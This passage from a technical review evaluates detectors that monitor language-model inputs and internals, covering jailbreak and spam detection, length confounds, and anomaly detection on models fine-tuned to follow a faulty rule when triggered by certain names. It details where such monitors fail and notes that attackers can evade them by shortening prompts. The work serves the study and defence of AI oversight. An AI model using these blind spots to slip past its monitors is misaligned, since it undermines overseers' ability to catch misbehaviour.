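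The calculation requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if all the inputs are independent draws from one source. It fails when the mix of valid requests changes. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 0.5% of short requests and 5.5% of long ones. If a tenth of requests are long, the overall rate is 1%. If a product launch raises the share of long requests to half, the overall rate rises to 3%, even though requests of each length are no more unusual than before.

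Changes in wording can harm detection much more. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 valid banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. A gate using Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them, although a control with unchanged data suggests that its threshold allowed for about 5% false rejections. The linear probe rejected only 13% of the paraphrases, but its AUROC was 0.45 on a hard division between similar banking requests. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.958 for a linear probe on the same banking dataset, and its main text does not explain the difference.

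An operator can watch for a break in calibration by tracking how often the gate rejects inputs. SCOPE keeps a running product that starts at 1. If the allowed rejection rate is ε and the operator wants to detect a rise to p, each rejection multiplies the product by p/ε and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − ε). With ε at 5% and p at 20%, these factors are 4 and about 0.84. As long as the true rejection rate is at most 5%, the product does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gate starts rejecting 30% of inputs, the product typically reaches 20 after about ten inputs.

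This check combines weak evidence well. On the banking division, Mahalanobis distance rejected only 18% of the foreign requests, but the product raised an alarm in 76% of the test streams. The alarm applies to the whole stream, so it does not identify which requests are foreign. Customers who merely change their wording can also set it off. Li and colleagues tested it on shuffled stored data and note that live traffic may change over time or in response to the gate's decisions.

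### How many alarms are real

Even a threshold that meets its target error rate can produce mostly false alarms when bad inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of the bad inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

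In general, if a share π of inputs is bad, the monitor detects a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

| Bad inputs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
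| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |

Perfect detection would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise it to about half. A rate that low requires a threshold far out in the tail of the scores for valid inputs, where a calibration sample has few examples.

The monitor in this example is also much better than the probes are under distribution shift. If the scores of good and bad inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, detecting 95% of bad inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.998. The best high-stakes probe reached 0.774 on real conversations. At that AUROC, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would detect only about 10% of bad inputs, and about 1% of its alarms would be for inputs that are actually bad.

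The problem is much smaller where errors are common. Qwen2.5-7B got more than a third of the trivia questions wrong, so even a weak probe's alarms would often be right.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If the monitor with 95% detection refused every input it flagged, it would turn away 999 good inputs to stop 95 bad ones. If it instead passed flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check, that check would run on only 1.1% of the traffic.

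## What detectors still find when length and topic are held fixed

A detector can get a high AUROC on a test set without detecting what its developer intended. If the attacks are longer than the ordinary prompts, counting tokens will find many of them, and if they are about different subjects, a few distinctive words may be enough. Researchers can rule out these shortcuts by comparing inputs of the same length, or inputs that ask the same questions. Many detectors then do much worse, and some do no better than chance.

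### How length gets into an attention score

Attention heads in a language model combine information from different tokens. At position t, a head gives a weight to each of the t tokens read so far, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention. Like next-token entropy, it is highest when all the weights are equal, but its maximum, log t, rises as the text gets longer. The maximum is 6.69 bits at token 103 and 8.37 bits at token 331, the average lengths of the harmless prompts and the jailbreaks in one dataset used in *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* (Saghir, 2026). Saghir argues that detectors built on attention weights therefore partly measure length.

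The maximum possible entropy of an attention head grows with the length of the text, but its actual entropy may not. A head that always attends equally to the eight nearest tokens has an entropy of 3 bits at any length. Dividing by the logarithm of the length, as a detector called RAUQ does, removes the effect of length for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. But it makes the score of the eight-token head fall from 0.45 at token 103 to 0.36 at token 331. A developer therefore can't tell from the rising maximum alone how strongly a given score depends on length.

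Saghir measured how strongly detector scores correlate with text length on Qwen3-0.6B, using four kinds of foreign text: toxic chat messages, jailbreaks, hate speech and text-message spam. The absolute correlation was 0.84 to 0.91 for plain attention entropy and 0.62 to 0.91 for RAUQ, which estimates uncertainty from attention heads. It was 0.87 to 0.97 for CED, which compares distances between text embeddings. Saghir also reports a correlation of at least 0.61 for the confidence of WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful prompts.

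The logarithm doesn't explain all of these correlations. CED measures distances between vectors of a fixed size, and WildGuard outputs a probability, so neither has a maximum that rises with prompt length. Saghir observed their dependence on length in these datasets, and it could be weaker in others.

### What remains after matching for length

On average, the toxic messages were 2.6 times as long as the ordinary ones, the jailbreaks 3.2 times and the spam 2.5 times. Only the hate speech was about as long as its comparison texts. A detector that only counted tokens had an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam.

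Saghir sorted the prompts into ten groups by token count and dropped examples until each group held as many ordinary prompts as foreign ones, to keep detectors from scoring well on length alone. Suppose a test set has 20 short and 5 long ordinary prompts, and its foreign prompts are 5 short and 20 long attacks. A detector that checks only whether a prompt is long has an AUROC of 0.80. Matching keeps five prompts of each kind at each length, and the detector's AUROC drops to 0.50.

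The table gives AUROCs after matching.

| Foreign text | CED | RAUQ | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 0.509 | 0.530 | 0.509 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.612 |
| Hate speech | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.539 |
| Spam | 0.432 | 0.520 | 0.448 |
| Average | 0.491 | 0.511 | 0.527 |

With length and topic held fixed, detectors find little apart from the attention entropy signal on jailbreaks. Length may still be a useful clue in live traffic, but an operator can measure it just by counting tokens, and an attacker can write a shorter prompt. A long request can also help the attacker by diluting a suffix's effect on the prompt's average perplexity.

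Matching on length also shrinks the sample and limits the result to lengths that occur in both groups. In the spam test, only 118 of about 400 examples remained. A researcher with enough data can instead compute a separate AUROC for each range of lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector of unsupported model outputs, whose AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in four equal groups. The AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of the outputs, but that tenth had only 31 examples.

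### Topic in the embeddings, processing in the trajectory

Saghir proposes that a model's hidden states carry two kinds of evidence. An embedding mainly represents what a text is about. The trajectory is how hidden states change from layer to layer. It reflects how the model processes the text and might reveal an attack written in ordinary vocabulary.

The embedding score is the average distance from a prompt to its ten nearest ordinary prompts, where each prompt is represented by the average of its last-layer hidden states. The trajectory score uses nine numbers. Some measure how similar the hidden states are from one layer to the next, others measure how widely the states of different tokens spread out, and two compare the output of the attention heads with that of the MLP, the other main part of each layer. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from those of a few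 hundred ordinary prompts.

These are the length-matched AUROCs as the paper first reported them. "News topics" tests a change of subject. The second set of jailbreaks turned out to overlap with the first, despite its different name.

| Foreign text | Embedding | Trajectory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.702 |
| News topics | 0.924 | 0.751 | 0.539 |
| Toxic chat | 0.664 | 0.590 | 0.409 |
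| Hate speech | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.556 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.684 | 0.847 | 0.240 |
| Jailbreaks, second set | 0.691 | 0.764 | 0.253 |

Embeddings did better than the trajectory on foreign text with its own vocabulary, such as spam and news on a new topic. They did worse on jailbreaks, which mostly use the same words as ordinary requests.

Saghir also applied the nearest-neighbour score to the token vectors that enter the first layer. On spam, the AUROC rose from 0.442 at this input to 0.939 at the last layer. On jailbreaks, it rose from 0.389 to 0.684, although the input AUROC was 0.759 without matching. Saghir concludes that the layers produce most of the signal. Hate speech was the exception, where the AUROC fell from 0.585 to 0.530.

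Seven separate embedding models, with up to 4 billion parameters, had AUROCs between 0.10 and 0.48 on jailbreaks. An AUROC of 0.10 means that jailbreaks usually sat closer to the harmless reference prompts than other harmless prompts did, so a detector with the opposite rule would have scored 0.90. That score doesn't support Saghir's description of such models as blind to these attacks.

### Distances that point the wrong way

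The trajectory score had the same problem. The revised paper, retitled *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, shows that the original average of 0.721 over the four main tasks depended on using labelled test data to choose whether a large or a small distance meant "foreign" in each task. A running monitor has to make this choice in advance. When Saghir always treated a large distance as suspicious, the AUROC fell from 0.580 to 0.420 on toxic chat and from 0.605 to 0.395 on hate speech, while jailbreaks and spam stayed at about 0.85. On fresh examples from the same four sources, the average was 0.575.

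The cause is a general weakness of distance scores. The average squared distance of a group from the reference centre has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's own centre + spread of the group around that centre.

The centre of the toxic messages was slightly farther from the reference centre than that of ordinary messages, which added 0.52, but the toxic messages were so similar to one another that their smaller spread subtracted 2.09. On average, they were therefore closer to the reference centre than ordinary messages. For example, suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 4 for ordinary prompts, and mean 1 and variance 1 for foreign ones. The average squared distance from zero is then 4 for the ordinary prompts and 1 + 1 = 2 for the foreign ones.

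Saghir tested this explanation by stretching the toxic examples around their own centre until they were as spread out as the ordinary ones, which raised the AUROC from 0.457 to 0.572. This helps diagnose the failure, but it cannot be used to fix the monitor because stretching requires knowing which examples are toxic.

The nine numbers can still be useful to a classifier trained on labeled examples. On a new set of ironic and sincere tweets, the distance had an AUROC of 0.435, and a logistic regression on the same numbers had 0.614. But the logistic regression needs examples of the foreign text, and a distance score is meant to work without them.

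There are also reasons to doubt the good results on jailbreaks. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts came from different collections, so the trajectory may partly reflect how each collection was written. On two other collections of attacks, JailbreakBench and JailbreakHub, the trajectory score's AUROCs were 0.623 and 0.500. Computing the larger set of 39 candidate features took 432 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 86 for an ordinary forward pass, although most of the extra time was spent on calculations outside the GPU.

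### The same questions under different names

Jailbreaks and spam differ from ordinary prompts in content, whatever their length. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this difference by using the same kinds of question throughout and making the model's behaviour depend on a name in the prompt. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from the "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer, when it contained a name from the "Bob" group.

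The detector has to flag the Bob prompts. Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, means looking for unusual processing inside a model without having to understand it.

In an earlier experiment with one name per group, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. They could have done this by recognizing the name "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names in each group. The trusted data, which define normal behaviour, contain four names from the Alice group and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contain the other twelve names from the Alice group, twelve from the Bob group and the hardest quarter of the questions. Even a normal test prompt therefore has a new name and a harder question, and a good detector has to ignore both changes.

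The detectors read two main kinds of features. Activations are the hidden states themselves. Attributions estimate how much each attention head contributes to the answer. If a is the output of a head on this prompt and ā is its average output, the effect of replacing one with the other is roughly

(ā − a) · ∂L/∂a,

where L is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". For example, if a is (2, 1), ā is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), removing what is special about this prompt would shift the answer by −0.5, towards "No". If the model relies on different heads when it answers as Bob, the attributions should differ even where the hidden states look normal.

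In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted data and must catch the first Bob prompt it receives. Johnston and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures whether a new point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. In the offline setting, the detector also has the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts. The best offline score is based on directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data does.

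That works well when anomalies are common. If a share π of the prompts is shifted by d standard deviations in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + π(1 − π)d². For a shift of 3 standard deviations, the variance rises to 3.25 if half the prompts are shifted, but only to 1.009 if one in a thousand is, which is too small an increase to detect in a batch of ordinary size. Bob prompts were common in these tests, so we can learn little from the offline results about detecting rare anomalies.

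An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiments, reports average AUROCs of 0.871 online and 0.936 offline for Mistral activations. The later paper reports 0.816 for the same online method. On Llama, the best averages were 0.762 online and 0.791 offline.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table covers online detectors. Its "best" columns show scores for detectors chosen using the test labels, so no operator could count on getting them.

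| Questions about | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
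| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Detection was good on arithmetic in both models and unreliable elsewhere. Some of the low figures have simple explanations. On the science and hemisphere questions, Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science data, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, an accidental shift that affected normal and anomalous prompts alike. Llama did learn the two behaviours for populations and sentiment, but detection there was still close to chance on average.

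Johnston and colleagues found that the choice of score on the activations made little difference. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. Attributions behaved more independently, with a correlation of 0.60, and EleutherAI found them notably better than activations on the sentence-implication questions in Mistral. Combining the two did not raise the average AUROC.

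The detectors also seem to respond to the Bob mode whether or not it produces a mistake. In EleutherAI's figures for Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.856 where they differ. An alarm is therefore not evidence that a particular answer is wrong. On modular addition, Mistral's behaviour hardly depended on the name, yet detection was good, so some detectors may still have been responding to the name itself.

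### Sparser hidden states and more active features

One detector for Llama used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features often correspond to concepts a person can name. The detector counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted data, and its average AUROC was 0.737.

Two papers use counts like this to describe unfamiliar inputs in general, and at first they seem to disagree. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the last hidden states get sparser, with activity concentrated in fewer coordinates, as tasks get harder through more difficult questions, longer contexts or more answer choices. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that typos and jailbreak prompts make a model use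 more concepts, many of them spurious.

The first paper counts coordinates of the hidden state and the second counts learned features, and one count can rise while the other falls. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and an autoencoder has two features, which point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The state (3, 3) has two nonzero coordinates but needs only the first feature. The state (4, 0) has one nonzero coordinate but needs both features, since (2, 2) + (2, −2) = (4, 0). Going from the first state to the second makes the hidden state sparser but increases the number of active features.

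The papers also study different inputs. A hard mathematics problem can be well written, and a question with a typo can be easy. So the findings don't contradict each other, but showing how they are related would require an experiment that computes both counts on the same prompts.

Prompt length could affect both difficulty and the number of distinct features an autoencoder activates. Jin and colleagues treat a longer context as one form of difficulty, and a longer prompt gives the autoencoder more chances to activate a new feature. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active for every token, so their count across a prompt can only rise when different tokens activate different features.

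Jin and colleagues note that the trend may not be obvious in individual inputs, which limits its use in a monitor. Suppose hard prompts are sparser than easy ones by 0.2 standard deviations on average. With 200 prompts of each kind, the difference would be about twice its standard error, but the AUROC for classifying individual prompts would be only 0.56. Jin and colleagues instead use sparsity to choose worked examples whose difficulty suits the prompt.

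### Whether these methods answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no better scoring rule can fix such failures. They mainly discuss image classifiers trained only on familiar data. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and nothing in its training makes an airplane look unusual in those features. Feature distance shows whether an input's features are unusual, and output uncertainty shows whether the classifier strongly favors one of its familiar labels, but neither directly shows whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

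In one test, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had to flag pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because the classifier's training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Even when useful features exist, they are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used foreign images to pick out the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of foreign inputs to expect.

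Uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for out-of-distribution ones. A photograph that shows several objects, for example, is familiar but has more than one correct label. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution ones on average.

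Li and colleagues found the same in a language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two datasets it was not trained on. The SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data. The classifier may therefore label many SNLI examples correctly, and accepting those may be right.

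For a language model, entropy has the same limitation, since it measures uncertainty about the next token. The loss on a whole text x is more relevant because it estimates p(x), the text's probability under the training distribution. Li and colleagues argue that a detector also needs p(x | foreign), because whether x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x).

They illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data exactly flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left flags the largest values and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible here. If the foreign data were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.855, but the wrong one would score 0.079. The accurate model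 is safer for someone who knows nothing about the foreign data, but building an optimal detector requires knowledge of those data.

Defenders can argue that larger models trained on broader data learn many features that no single task requires, and that some of these will separate foreign inputs from familiar ones. Embeddings from pretrained language models detected far shifts well without any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but find that it does so slowly. With their largest image model, even a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and foreign examples fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong a claim because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better.

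Another defence is to use several models and flag inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement disappears as the in-distribution data grow without limit, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. That holds in their experiment, which fitted only the last layer of a network. More flexible models can agree on all in-distribution inputs and still disagree on others, but they may not disagree on the particular input a monitor has to catch.

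A developer can also train the detector on examples of out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier flagged bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice. A likelihood ratio to a base model avoids relying on such a narrow set of examples, but it fails on text that the base model also predicts poorly, such as misspelled spam.

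The best reply is that many operators care more about errors than about where an input came from. If a classifier handles unfamiliar reviews as well as familiar ones, the uncertainty score does not need to flag them. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they think many applications need models that handle changed inputs more than detectors that flag them. Training a classifier to be uncertain on unfamiliar images improved detection on most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on altered versions of familiar images. However, the reply does not cover errors that a model makes with high confidence.
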